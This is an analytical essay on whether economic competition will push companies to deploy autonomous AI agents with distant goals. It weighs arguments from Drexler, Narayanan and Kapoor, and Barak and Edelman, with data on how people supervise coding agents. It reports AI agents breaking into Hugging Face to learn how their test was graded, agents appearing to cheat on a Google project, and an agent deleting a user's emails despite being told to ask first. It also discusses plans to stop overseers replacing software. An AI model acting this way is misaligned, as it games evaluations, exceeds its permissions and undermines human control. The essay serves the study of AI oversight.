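Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, imagined an economy of AI systems that together could do anything a general agent could, which he called "comprehensive AI services". *Implications of the Comprehensive AI Services Framework on AI Safety Research* (Lee, 2021) describes a service as a system that delivers bounded results for a specific task, using bounded resources in bounded time. A translation service, for example, might get a few seconds of computing time to translate a contract, and would stop once it delivered the translation. If a service were missing, other services would design, test and install it. Others would coordinate the rest, so a customer might seem to be dealing with a single system.

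Drexler argues that developers would prefer specialised services because customers pay for results such as a translation, a proof or a safe drive home, and no single result requires every ability. Being able to develop new AI systems wouldn't help a translation system translate. Training it for quality and low cost would push it to use all its computing for translation, so even if it had learned a great deal of chemistry and psychology, it would use that knowledge only to translate.

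Keeping development separate from use also makes the products better. A finished product stays the same until its next upgrade, so developers can test it thoroughly before release. They can pool driving data from millions of miles a day across a fleet of self-driving cars and use it to improve every car. They can also have independent systems propose rival designs and look for faults in each other's work.

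Drexler applies this to cancer research, where other writers had feared that an agent told to find a cure might steal resources or kidnap people for experiments. He points out that biomedical research involves very different jobs, such as modelling cells, running experiments, allocating money and treating patients, and finds it hard to imagine developers training one generic system to do them all as a single task. The law already requires human oversight of much of this work, so he counts oversight as part of the job.

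Drexler's forecast that AI systems would be specialised has held up poorly, since a single language model can translate, write code and answer medical questions. Four years after making it, he acknowledged that language models might offer a more direct route to general agents than he had thought. But he still knew of no persuasive argument for preferring one powerful agent to a group of equally capable task-focused ones.

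Drexler's AI services include "stable, task-focused agents". He thinks an agent that modifies itself and pursues open-ended goals of its own offers "no compelling value". *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* notes that many of his arguments are about self-improving or unbounded agents, while Carlsmith worries about a wider class. Even if Drexler is right, companies could still come to depend on autonomous agents, each with a task and an end date. His case therefore counts against step 4 much more than against step 2.

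Open-ended agents might still find customers. A reader of Drexler's later comments observed that services may supply everything the productive economy needs, but they don't satisfy someone who wants an agent to make him money by any available means, with hardly any supervision.

Drexler himself thinks that people will probably build general agents "unless actively prevented", because many dream of doing so and services able to build almost any AI could build general agents too. He therefore accepts something close to the conclusion of the five steps, but he denies that military or economic competition makes such agents necessary.

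He also answers the argument from speed. He agrees that competition will push people to give AI control of fast tactical actions, such as guiding missiles or trading shares. But he thinks quality matters more than speed in strategy, and that a system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options. In an emergency, a leader could pick one of those options on instinct, or rely on a flexible plan approved in advance.

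If a strategy lasts a year and a human takes a day to choose it, the choice uses less than 0.3% of the time. But that share depends on how fast the world is changing. If events moved a hundred times faster, the strategy would last less than four days, and a day spent choosing it would use more than a quarter of that time.

### How much work really needs a planner?

Before giving his reasons to expect APS systems, Carlsmith lists five considerations against them, drawing heavily on an unpublished document by the researcher Ben Garfinkel:

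- Many tasks, such as translating or classifying proteins, don't seem to require planning or an understanding of power, and perhaps the hardest jobs break down into tasks like these.
- Specialised systems, like specialised factory workers, may be more efficient and have less need to plan.
- The AI systems of the day mostly lacked one or both abilities, which may be a clue to what will be valuable later.
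- The dangers of planners give people a reason to build something else.
- Planners may deserve moral concern themselves, which is another reason to avoid building them.

The third consideration has lost most of its force since 2021, because companies now sell agents that work through long coding jobs. The last two matter only to developers who care about the danger or the morality, and Carlsmith notes that not all developers will.

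The first two arguments are more serious because they are about the work itself. Carlsmith limits the first to current levels of performance. Translating a sentence may take no planning, but someone translating a novel has to choose a name in chapter one that still allows the pun in chapter thirty. As for the second, specialised systems that don't plan individually may still plan in combination.

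### Four systems, one strategy

Carlsmith's automated company, with its plan generator, earnings predictor, legal and ethical judge, and task splitter, shows how. Suppose the first three produce these figures:

| Plan | Earnings in the first year | Earnings over five years | Chance that the panel approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut maintenance | +$10m | −$6m | 90% |
| Build a factory | −$20m | +$40m | 90% |
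| Buy the rivals' only supplier and cut them off | $0 | +$60m | 10% |

If the company rejects any plan with less than a 50% chance of approval and ranks the rest by five-year earnings, it builds the factory. If it ranks the rest by first-year earnings instead, it cuts maintenance. If it removes the approval requirement and ranks every plan by five-year earnings, it buys the supplier.

The combination is an agent if the task splitter sends the tasks straight to machines that carry them out, and tool AI if the directors vote on the plan first. In both cases, the combination's choices serve a distant goal, earnings up to five years away, even though the task splitter does not take earnings into account. A company can therefore end up with what step 4 describes without building any single component that has a distant goal.

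This kind of distant goal is unusually easy to control, because the company can read it in the earnings predictor's specification and shorten it from five years to one. Directors can also read the plans as they pass from one system to the next. It is much harder to find and change a goal that training has produced inside a single neural network.

The combination can still seek power. If stopping the directors from replacing the software would raise predicted earnings, a plan to stop them will score well. The plan generator can produce such a plan without having survival as a goal. Whether the plan is rejected then depends on the legal and ethical judge.

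A judge that screens plans for legality gives less protection as the generator proposes more of them. Suppose the generator proposes 10,000 plans, of which 100 are both illegal and more profitable than any legal one, and the judge wrongly passes 2% of illegal plans. There is about an 87% chance that at least one illegal plan gets through, in which case the company will adopt an illegal plan because it will choose the most profitable one that passed. If the generator had proposed only ten plans, with the same 1% being illegal, the chance would be about 0.2%.

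Drexler's independent checks would help a lot here. A second judge with the same error rate would cut the 87% to about 4% if the two judges' mistakes were unrelated. Two judges trained on the same data would probably share many mistakes, so the gain would be smaller.

Drexler also argues that a system of AI services isn't equivalent to a single agent maximising a utility function. That is plausible for a market in which services compete and work for different customers, but less so for Carlsmith's four systems, which the company designed to serve one objective. Drexler himself says more study is needed on how to avoid agent-like behaviour among interacting services.

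### Where the intelligence comes from

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, accepts that agents are useful and that people will build them, and he doesn't insist on keeping a person in the loop. He disagrees with Branwen about how systems become intelligent. He thinks it is hard to find a better way to turn computing power into intelligence than training a model to make predictions on a fixed body of data. The resulting model is not an agent but an "intelligence forklift" that does the hard work for agents. He describes GPT-3.5 as a forklift, which took 99.9% of the computing, plus a light adapter that made it a useful chatbot. On this view, agents and tools specialise rather than compete.

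The way developers make today's agents partly supports him. They start with a model that has learned to predict text, which isn't an agent but supplies most of the knowledge. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks such as repairing a program, runs commands and sees the results, and training strengthens whatever led to success. But when OpenAI introduced o1 in 2024, it reported that the model kept improving with more reinforcement learning, which suggests that this stage can add ability as well as willingness to act.

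Karnofsky had meanwhile lost confidence in tools. His *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (Karnofsky 2016) says that he had changed his mind about the risks of advanced AI, and a longer document, Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, gives his reasons. Reinforcement learning might make an effective agent much easier and faster to build than an effective tool, and deep learning seemed to make it extremely hard to see how a program reached its answers. He thought the tool approach still had some potential but was more likely to prove infeasible than he had previously believed.

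He seems to have been right about transparency, since a language model doesn't contain a neat list of actions and scores for its user to inspect. He was too worried about feasibility, because text prediction turned out to be a good way to make capable tools. His separation of calculating from acting still exists in a cruder form, in that a coding agent outputs its next command as text and ordinary software executes it. That software could instead show the command to a person and wait.

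Because the underlying model (Barak's "forklift") remains separate from its adapter, it is also easy to turn a tool into an agent. If an agent's adapter cost as small a share of the model's price as the one Barak describes, a company that had spent $100 million on the model could add the adapter for about $100,000. Even if reinforcement learning cost as much as the model, the company would already have paid half the price of an agent. The customer can then change a setting that controls whether the system waits for approval.

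Requiring a user's approval before a tool's plan is carried out doesn't guarantee much if the user can't judge the plan. A reader of *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* imagined a tool that works out how to achieve peace on earth and asks its user to press Enter. In this scenario the user does so, and two years later only crickets are left.

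## The case that customers will keep AI supervised

A company that buys an AI agent usually bears the consequences of the agent's mistakes. If the agent orders the wrong parts or deletes customer records, the company loses money and may also be sued or lose its reputation. So even if tools can't match a flexible agent, buyers have a selfish reason to keep the agent under control. If they all act on it, step 3 fails, because competition will spread supervised agents rather than autonomous ones.

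The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the most developed version of this case in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades and stayed under human control. Their argument does not cover military AI.

### Supervision without constant approval

Narayanan and Kapoor agree with Branwen that requiring a person to approve every action removes most of the benefit of automation, so the person either becomes a rubber stamp or loses to a less safe competitor. But they consider this an extreme form of oversight, and they list many others. A company can audit a system before and during use, or have software alert someone when the system behaves oddly. It can give the system access only to what the task needs and make its actions reversible. It can also install circuit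 breakers, which halt everything when losses or activity pass a set limit.

Suppose a company uses an agent to pay invoices. The company lets the agent pay known suppliers up to $2,000 each, holds every payment for a day so that staff can cancel it, and freezes the account if the day's payments reach $50,000. Nobody approves ordinary invoices, but the agent can't lose more than $50,000 in a day. A similar limit would have prevented most of Knight Capital's loss.

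Narayanan and Kapoor also answer the argument from speed. In a nuclear reactor, narrow automatic systems handle whatever has to happen faster than a person can react, while people control the plant as a whole. They think few other jobs need superhuman speed.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more human work to consist of specifying tasks for AI systems and supervising the results, much as factory workers went from making things by hand to watching assembly lines. Companies will always be tempted to remove these people and let AI do whole jobs, but Narayanan and Kapoor think the risks will hold companies back, since "poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense."

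Narayanan and Kapoor support this partly with the slow spread of machine learning in sensitive decisions. In earlier work they had compiled about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour, for example to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Most still relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods. They attribute this largely to safety, because complex models fail in ways that tests don't reveal. Epic, a medical software company, sold a tool for predicting sepsis that seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of the tool's inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis.

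The sepsis tool is an odd choice of example, because hospitals bought it. It shows that bad software loses its appeal once someone measures its performance, but also that buyers may not measure it until patients already rely on it. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects the prediction that worries about safety will delay adoption for decades. It also says that controlling AI systems from outside is not enough without alignment, which means training the systems themselves to behave as intended.

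Self-driving cars are a better example. Narayanan and Kapoor compare four companies. Waymo had a reputation for caution, the best safety results and the strongest market position. Cruise expanded more aggressively, had worse results, lost its licence and was about to close when they wrote. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which was notoriously lax about safety. Tesla, often accused of using its customers as test drivers, was facing lawsuits and regulators. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that caution caused success. They may be right, but four companies are a small sample, and a regulator revoked Cruise's licence, so market pressure wasn't the only cause.

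Waymo's success also complicates this argument, because the company that took the most care over safety used its good record to remove the driver from cars that carry passengers.

Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to the fear that an AI system will take a goal too literally. If someone tells a robot to fetch paperclips as fast as possible and it ignores traffic laws or steals the paperclips, its owner will shut it down and have it redesigned long before anyone trusts it with more. They think agents trained to maximise a single objective over a long period would be more ineffective than dangerous in the real world. If so, customers would reject many of the systems that step 4 predicts. But customers' rejections only remove faults that appear in early, low-stakes use. A fault that appears once in a hundred thousand tasks, or only when the agent has more power, would remain.

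### When is it worth checking?

A buyer who cares only about money will supervise an agent when the checks save more than they cost. Suppose a review costs c per task and catches a share q of errors. The agent makes an error with probability p, and an error that nobody catches costs the company L. The review then saves an average of qpL per task, so it pays as long as

qpL > c

In an invented example, reviewing a task costs $5 (c) and catches 80% of errors (q), and each uncaught error costs $1,000 (L). If the agent errs in 1% of tasks, the review saves an average of $8 per task, so it is worth buying. At an error rate of 0.5%, it saves only $4, which is less than it costs. The break-even error rate is c/(qL), or 0.625%.

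Over 10,000 tasks, the totals are:

| Error rate | Errors made | Cost with no review | Cost with review | Cheaper choice | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | $100,000 | $70,000 | Review | 20 |
| 0.5% | 50 | $50,000 | $60,000 | No review | 50 |

The agent has become twice as reliable, but the number of errors that get through has risen from 20 to 50 because the company has stopped checking its work. The decision was sensible, as the company's costs have fallen by $20,000. Companies can therefore stop supervising AI systems because the systems have improved, without anybody being careless.

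Some changes would make the review worthwhile again. If the company gives its more reliable agent bigger jobs, L goes up, and at an error rate of 0.5% the review saves money once an error costs more than $1,250. Checks can also become cheaper. Suppose monitoring software costs 10 cents per task and sends 2% of tasks to the $5 reviewer, which adds an average of 10 cents per task. If the software and the reviewer together catch 60% of errors, this arrangement saves money until the error rate falls below one in 3,000.

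That is probably the best reply available to Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect such mixtures of people and software. It keeps supervision going much longer. But the reviewer now sees only one task in fifty, and most of the supervision depends on whether one piece of software detects another's mistakes.

The calculation also assumes that the company knows p, which is hard to learn when errors are rare. Suppose an agent makes a $1 million error once in 100,000 tasks. With the same reviewer, each review again costs $5 and saves $8 on average. A company that gives the agent 10,000 tasks a year has about a 61% chance of seeing no such error in five years. By then it will have spent $250,000 on reviews, and somebody will probably propose cutting them.

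The programmer Simon Willison quotes a warning that this is already happening with language models. Most of the time nothing goes wrong, so companies become less careful or stop checking altogether, reasoning that "it worked last time." Willison notes that people have partly blamed the Challenger space shuttle disaster on the same habit. Reviewers get complacent too. If the reviewer in the first example starts catching only half the errors, at an error rate of 1% the review saves $5, no more than it costs.

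Insurance could encourage companies to guard against rare disasters. An insurer that covered a hundred companies like the one with the $1 million risk would see about ten of these errors a year if nobody reviewed the work, which is enough to estimate how often they happen. Before adding its own costs and profit, the insurer could charge $10 per task without review and $2 with it. Each company would then save $3 per task after paying the reviewer, even if it had never had an accident. This only works if the companies would otherwise have to pay for the damage.

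### Costs that fall on other people

L in the formula is the loss to the company that decides whether to check. Suppose an error still does $1,000 of damage, but the company bears only $400 of it and strangers bear the rest. At an error rate of 1%, a $5 review prevents $8 of damage per task but saves the company only $3.20. A selfish company will drop the review, but it would keep the review if a court could make it pay the full $1,000.

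Narayanan and Kapoor accept that races to the bottom on safety have been extremely common, for example in garment factories, meatpacking plants, steamboats, mines and early aviation. Companies could leave others to bear the costs of poor safety, and buyers and workers found it hard to judge the danger. The races ended when regulation made the companies bear those costs. So the claim that market forces will keep AI under control depends on laws that make carelessness expensive.

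Narayanan and Kapoor also discuss social media, where they think market forces failed. Companies let AI systems choose what people see, and when TikTok relied heavily on such recommendations, its rivals came under pressure to do the same. Narayanan and Kapoor think the market failed partly because it is hard to show that a feed caused a particular harm, whereas everyone can see when a car hits somebody. They expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media. They add that a company might be so large that its bankruptcy would do little to make up for the harm it caused, for instance if an agent running almost every consumer device destroyed people's data on a huge scale.

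In 2026, hundreds of agents that OpenAI was testing got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how the test was grading them. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* argues that known control methods would have prevented this and that OpenAI hadn't used them. It also revises the earlier argument, conceding that it relied too heavily on companies taking basic precautions and gave too little attention to the dangers of developing and testing AI systems. It calls for policymakers to make clear that AI companies are liable for what their agents do.

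This is a substantial concession. The break-in harmed an outsider, as one would fear from the formula, and no customer could have refused the product because OpenAI was still testing it. The same essay says that the agents were bad at hiding what they had done and were still far from causing serious harm, and that the public reaction was fierce. That supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that warnings will come before disasters. They say it is not yet clear whether the companies will change their behaviour in response, and they treat this as a test of their theory.

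Some users want to cause harm. Narayanan and Kapoor point out in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), their reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, that an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organisation to adopt AI. An attacker also doesn't count the victim's loss as his own, so he has no market incentive to supervise his agent on the victim's behalf. For these cases, Narayanan and Kapoor rely on stronger defences elsewhere.

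### How much freedom do users give their agents?

The best evidence on what buyers do comes from Anthropic, which sells AI models. Its *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined the company's coding agent, Claude Code, and its API, an interface that other companies use to build agents on Anthropic's models. For the API, the researchers had Claude classify a sample of 998,481 tool calls, which are single actions such as running code or sending a message.

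A human appeared to be in the loop in some way for about 73% of these actions, though not necessarily approving each one. About 80% came from agents that seemed to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for approval. Only 0.8% looked irreversible. Nearly half the actions were in software engineering, where people can usually undo a bad change.

These figures support Narayanan and Kapoor's view, but they are rough. Claude made the classifications, and for privacy reasons the researchers couldn't read the underlying data to check them. Some of the riskiest actions were probably tests rather than real work. The study may also have missed some supervision, since a customer's staff might review an agent's work later in systems that Anthropic can't see. Anthropic also sells agents, so it has an interest in finding that people use them safely.

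The Claude Code data show how supervision changes as people get used to an agent. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action. People who had used it fewer than 50 times turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people who had used it around 750 times. Some of the increase may come from users finally changing a setting they never liked, but many had most likely come to trust the agent.

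Experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people who had used it about ten times. A turn is the stretch of work between Claude starting and stopping. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving actions to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, however, stresses that experienced users don't intervene much more often.

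Both descriptions fit the numbers, and the reasons for the interruptions don't show which is right. In Claude's own classification, the most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% of interruptions happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. The people interrupting are mostly trying to get a job done, and the figures don't show whether they would notice a dangerous action in time.

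On the API, humans were involved in some way in 87% of actions in the simplest tasks but only 67% in highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Complex work isn't necessarily more dangerous, and it takes longer to check, so even a sensible buyer may not supervise it more closely. Someone can approve a one-line edit in seconds, but approving every step of a compiler might take longer than the buyer is willing to spend on the whole project.

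Claude Code partly makes up for this by supervising itself. On the most complex tasks, it stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. About 35% of its stops were to offer a choice between approaches and 11% were to get approval. These stops help only when the agent detects its own uncertainty, so they don't prevent confident mistakes.

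Anthropic thinks users still give its models less freedom than the models can handle. Half of all turns in Claude Code lasted less than about 45 seconds. Even the 99.9th-percentile turn lasted only about 45 minutes in early January 2026, though that was nearly twice as long as three months earlier. The increase was smooth across model releases, which suggests that users' habits were changing as well as the models. Anthropic also compares these times with METR's task horizon for Claude Opus 4.5, but it admits that the two measure different things.

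If users really are holding back, Narayanan and Kapoor would predict that. But users who give an agent more freedom as they gain experience are doing what the break-even formula predicts, and many more users will become experienced. A later analysis by Anthropic found that Claude Code users now spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. Anthropic's own staff seem to have gone further in giving it freedom as they gain experience. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, and their interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

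### Cheap tasks and expensive responsibility

Economists would expect supervision to vary with the type of task. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) argue that people want agents for the results and may accept somewhat worse decisions if that saves them enough effort. They don't expect consumers to insist on perfect AI agents, any more than consumers insist on perfect human ones. But buyers will want to know when an agent is likely to fail.

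Shahidi and colleagues also expect agents to take on jobs that nobody would have bothered with before. These are the jobs where supervision is least likely. Suppose an agent can save a household $3 a month by looking through its bills, but checking the agent's work would take $5 worth of somebody's time. The household will either use the agent unchecked from the start or not use it.

Other jobs require somebody to answer for the result. In *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary* (2026), an interview with the political scientist Yascha Mounk, Narayanan divides such work into deciding what to do, doing it, and delivering it, which includes checking it and taking responsibility for it. He estimates that each part makes up about a third of a software engineer's job. He says that AI now writes most of the code, but that companies employ growing numbers of engineers, whose other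 duties have expanded to fill the time saved.

Mounk objects that this may only reflect the current stage of the technology. Agents might learn to choose worthwhile problems and to test code against a company's needs, and new firms might organise around AI from the start. The arrangement may also be unstable for an economic reason. Even if AI did the middle third instantly, the human parts would take as long as before and would limit any further speedup (Amdahl's law), so the pressure to automate them too would grow.

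Narayanan's division of labour also leaves room for a lot of autonomy. A manager can take full responsibility for a finished product without watching the agent make it. She can decide on Monday what she wants, let the agent work alone until Friday, and then test the result. So a company can keep people accountable and still adopt agents that act alone for long periods.

In May 2026, Google presented a project of roughly this kind, saying that a team of agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) noted in *Did Google's AI agents really build an operating system for $916?* that the prompt was many thousands of lines long. After the agents appeared to cheat on an earlier run, Google's team added measures against cheating, including an agent assigned to detect it, and ran the project again. Google said that nobody guided or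 corrected the agents during the final run, but it didn't define human intervention or report whether anyone had to approve or restart anything. The critics still accept that the project adds to the evidence that agents can work nearly alone for very long periods. People seem to have exercised much of their control at the start, through a very long specification.

### Personal agents with little to hold them back

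People at home don't have the managers, lawyers and auditors who might object to an unsupervised agent at a company, so open-source personal agents give some idea of what people choose when little restrains them. The best-known is OpenClaw, which runs on the user's own computer and connects an AI model to services such as email and messaging. Less than three months after its developer started it in late November 2025, it had 600 contributors and 196,000 stars on GitHub, a site for sharing code, according to a post by Willison (2026). A star is more like a bookmark than a download, so the count measures enthusiasm better than use.

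Some of these users gave their agents a lot of freedom. United Nations University's *The Lobster in the Machine* repeats stories of an agent that negotiated $4,200 off the price of a car by email while its owner slept, and another that filed a legal rebuttal to an insurance company without being asked. A third owner found that his agent had set up a dating profile for him and was screening the matches. These are anecdotes, and people tend to pass on the most remarkable ones, but they could not have happened if the agents had asked for approval before each action.

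Users were careless about security too. A researcher told Krebs on Security (2026) that a quick search had found hundreds of servers for personal agents exposed on the internet. An intruder could read months of private messages, steal the agent's passwords and keys, and alter what the owner saw. The blog post *OpenClaw Creator Makes Strong Case Against OpenClaw*, from the openly hostile site flyingpenguin, says that OpenClaw loaded add-on skills without verifying or isolating them. It also says that the project's public chatbot at first had no protection except a written instruction to listen only to its creator.

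Agents don't always follow such instructions. In a post that Willison (2026) reproduced, one owner described telling OpenClaw to confirm before acting and then watching it delete her emails in bulk. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer hosting it.

Her case partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor, because she did want supervision. But she asked for it in an instruction that the agent could disregard. Letting the agent read and draft emails but not delete them would have been enough, because it couldn't have overridden that limit. This is the principle of least privilege, which Narayanan and Kapoor recommend and security engineers have followed for decades. Many people evidently don't apply it when they set up an agent at home, even though their own emails and passwords are at risk.

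This counts somewhat against the idea that self-interest is a reliable check. In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that they had seen no examples of rapid adoption in consequential tasks, even where no regulation prevented it, and that the speed of adoption would be important to watch. OpenClaw spread quickly, and access to someone's email and passwords is consequential for that person. But its early users were largely enthusiasts, and nobody seems to have measured what permissions most of them granted. In *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter says that Narayanan would apparently change his assessment significantly if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. OpenClaw hardly meets that standard, since one agent deleted its owner's emails after being told to ask first.

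There were also early signs that customers wanted something safer. Willison (2026), in *Andrej Karpathy talks about "Claws"*, quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who loved the idea of such agents but was suspicious of running OpenClaw. He was more interested in NanoClaw, a smaller alternative whose core of about 4,000 lines he could read and understand. The company AI.com advertised an easy and secure version of OpenClaw during the Super Bowl, although Willison noted that people could only reserve a name at the time. NanoClaw and AI.com's version were both attempts to make these agents less dangerous to own, but neither Karpathy nor AI.com was asking for an agent that did less by itself.

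## Whether planning far ahead gives AI an advantage

A company might give an agent a lot of freedom and still have no use for one that plans years ahead. Step 4 therefore requires a reason for companies to want such an agent, and the obvious one is that systems with distant goals would beat systems without them.

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue that planning far ahead probably wouldn't give AI much of an advantage over people. They expect AI to surpass people in fields such as software engineering and hacking, and they grant for the sake of argument that somebody could build an AI that plans over years. But by then people would have powerful AI too. An AI with long-term goals would therefore be competing with a person aided by short-term AI, and Barak and Edelman doubt that the person would be at much of a disadvantage.

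### What counts as long-term

Barak and Edelman say that an agent has a goal if the simplest explanation of everything it did is that it was trying to achieve that goal, subject to its other aims and constraints. They call a goal long-term if it needs planning on roughly the scale of taking over the world, in time, complexity and the number of agents involved. Maximising a company's value over the next decade is long-term, while winning a chess game, designing a cheap bridge and choosing stocks for the best return next week are short-term.

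The difference lies partly in when people can judge the work. An engineer can test a bridge design before anyone builds it, but nobody can confidently assess a company's ten-year strategy until the company has tried it.

This is a stricter requirement than step 4, which needs only an outcome months or years away. An agent that chose its actions for their effect on a product launch next spring would have a distant goal, but Barak and Edelman might well call it short-term. They also count systems that drive cars or execute trades as short-term AI, so their category is much wider than tool AI.

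They dispute the claim that in several key fields only AIs with long-term goals will be powerful, which would put any company or country without them at a severe disadvantage. An AI would need an advantage that large to take over, because it would have to defeat people who had AI of their own. But a company might buy an AI that plans far ahead for a much smaller advantage, such as 2% more profit.

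### A chief executive or an adviser?

Barak and Edelman imagine two companies. One has a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and the other is run entirely by AI. An AI adviser at the first company can simulate the effects of a decision and recommend an action, such as selling a product at a loss. It also has to explain how this would improve something the managers understand, such as market share. The managers then decide and check the results.

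The AI chief executive in the other company pursues strategies that have no such explanation. Barak and Edelman compare them to a chess program's queen sacrifice, which may be right only because there is a good answer to every possible reply, and to every reply after that. No single step would improve any figure the board could watch, and the benefits would come only if the company kept following the strategy, so the board would have to trust the AI blindly. Barak and Edelman see little or no evidence that such strategies work outside games. They also doubt that a savvy board would agree to this, since people can't even agree on how good human chief executives are.

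This leaves out the many strategies that are easy to explain but take years to pay off, such as building a battery factory. An adviser could propose the factory and a human could approve it, as Barak and Edelman would want. But if an AI then managed the project, it would still spend years making choices to reach a distant goal. A firm, particularly a small one, might give an AI that job because it costs less than a human manager, even if it is no better.

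### Forecasts that fade

The main argument, from Barak and Edelman, is that a more intelligent planner in business or politics has a large advantage at short range, but the advantage shrinks as the future becomes harder to predict. They think this resembles weather forecasting. A sophisticated model easily beats a simple one at forecasting tomorrow's weather, but both get worse further ahead, and eventually neither does better than the average for the time of year.

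Suppose the demand for a product moves around a fixed average. Each month it keeps 0.9 of the previous month's deviation and receives a random disturbance:

xₜ₊₁ = 0.9xₜ + noise

A perfect forecaster knows this rule and the present value exactly, and predicts that 0.9ᵏ of today's deviation will remain after k months. This prediction explains 0.9²ᵏ of the variance, which is 81% at one month, 35% at five months and 1.5% at twenty. A forecaster who explains half as much is about 40 percentage points behind at one month, 17 points behind at five, and less than one point behind at twenty. Greater intelligence can't widen the gap at twenty months, because the perfect forecaster already predicts everything that is predictable.

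Barak and Edelman say that the best long-range decisions need only limited skill because they rely on rules of thumb. *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), from the research project AI Impacts, replies that finding good rules of thumb and knowing how to use them can be very difficult. In chaotic systems, each extra bit of intelligence brings less benefit, but the benefit needn't fall to zero.

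How soon forecasts fail also varies enormously. AI Impacts estimates about ten days for the weather. In chaotic parts of the brain, small errors multiply in less than a second, while in the slow movement of rock in the Earth's mantle they probably take at least 100,000 years. If business forecasts stay useful for two or three years, Barak and Edelman's argument hardly applies to the nearer goals that step 4 includes.

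An agent can also pursue a distant outcome without being able to forecast it. AI Impacts gives the example of pinball, where nobody can predict the ball's path after a few bounces, but a good player can avoid the most chaotic parts of the board. In the demand example, suppose the company can adjust its advertising each month to cancel the deviation it expects. Only the new month's disturbance remains, so the variance falls by 81% in month twenty, just as it does in month one. The company needs only one-month forecasts to do this, which supports relying on short-term AI. But an agent with a distant goal can also keep correcting its course, so it isn't helpless in a chaotic world.

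### What if the effects accumulate?

In the demand example, everything drifts back to the average, which favours Barak and Edelman's argument. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, objected that many important things don't behave this way. Resources and technology can keep growing for as long as anyone cares about, and the economy has grown over long periods without settling at a fixed level.

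Suppose a better plan adds $1 million a year to a company's wealth, while luck moves it up or down with a standard deviation of $5 million a year. After one year, the chance that the company is richer than when it started is only 58%. The gains from the plan grow in proportion to time, but the standard deviation from luck grows with the square root of time, because good and bad years partly cancel out. After 25 years, the gains and the standard deviation are both $25 million, and the chance is 84%. After 100 years, the gains are $100 million and the standard deviation is $50 million, so the chance is about 98%, even if the company never predicts how any particular year will turn out.

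Barak answered that the future has a predictable part and a chaotic part. The predictable part may keep growing, but a fairly simple rule captures it about as well as anything can, and the chaotic part is just noise in the long run. Complicated rules are more sensitive to noise, so the simpler ones matter most in the long run. Kosoy wanted a more rigorous version of this argument before accepting it. She replied that fast and slow processes run at the same time, and that the state in which a fast process settles influences the slower ones. A planner can therefore start with the slow processes and work backwards to what it should do today.

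Kosoy seems right that unpredictability doesn't put a general limit on the value of planning. Barak's answer moves the dispute to whether the best lasting plans are simple. Some clearly are, such as reinvesting profits, and people follow them without AI, but choosing which of fifty new technologies to invest in is harder.

Barak and Edelman could say that an AI adviser would make that choice and explain it, since checking an answer is generally easier than finding it. They point out that quantum mechanics took thousands of years to discover, and undergraduates now learn it. But this fits badly with their definition of a long-term strategy as one that nobody can assess with confidence in advance. A board may understand an adviser's argument for a technology and still be unable to tell whether it is right.

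### The test scores of Swedish chief executives

For evidence about humans, Barak and Edelman use Swedish men's scores on the army's entrance tests, which Dal Bó and colleagues compiled by occupation. Annual earnings are in thousands of kronor.

| Occupation | Score | Standard deviations above average | Earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 0.4 | 675 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 0.6 | 1,046 |
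| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 0.6 | 679 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.7 | 802 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.9 | 568 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 1.0 | 530 |
| Doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 | 640 |

Barak and Edelman classify executives and politicians as having the longest planning horizons. They argue that if processing information quickly were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of cognitive test scores, about three standard deviations above average. But doctors score higher than the heads of large companies, who earn three times as much.

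Several people who replied to the essay pointed out a selection effect. Companies choose leaders for many qualities, and choosing someone for charisma or experience lowers leaders' average intelligence score even if more intelligence always helps. Suppose twelve independent traits matter equally and intelligence is one of them. People who are three standard deviations above average for the job as a whole will average only about 0.87 standard deviations above the mean in intelligence (3/√12), which is almost exactly the figure for large Swedish companies. This happens even though the example assumes no diminishing returns to intelligence.

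AI Impacts adds that a trade-off between intelligence and skills like charisma would produce the same pattern. The table also contains some contrary evidence, since scores rise with company size, and the head of a large company presumably has to look further ahead than the owner of a small one. The classification is doubtful too. One reader observed that mathematicians and software engineers often depend on long-term plans, while many companies care about the next quarter and many politicians about the next election.

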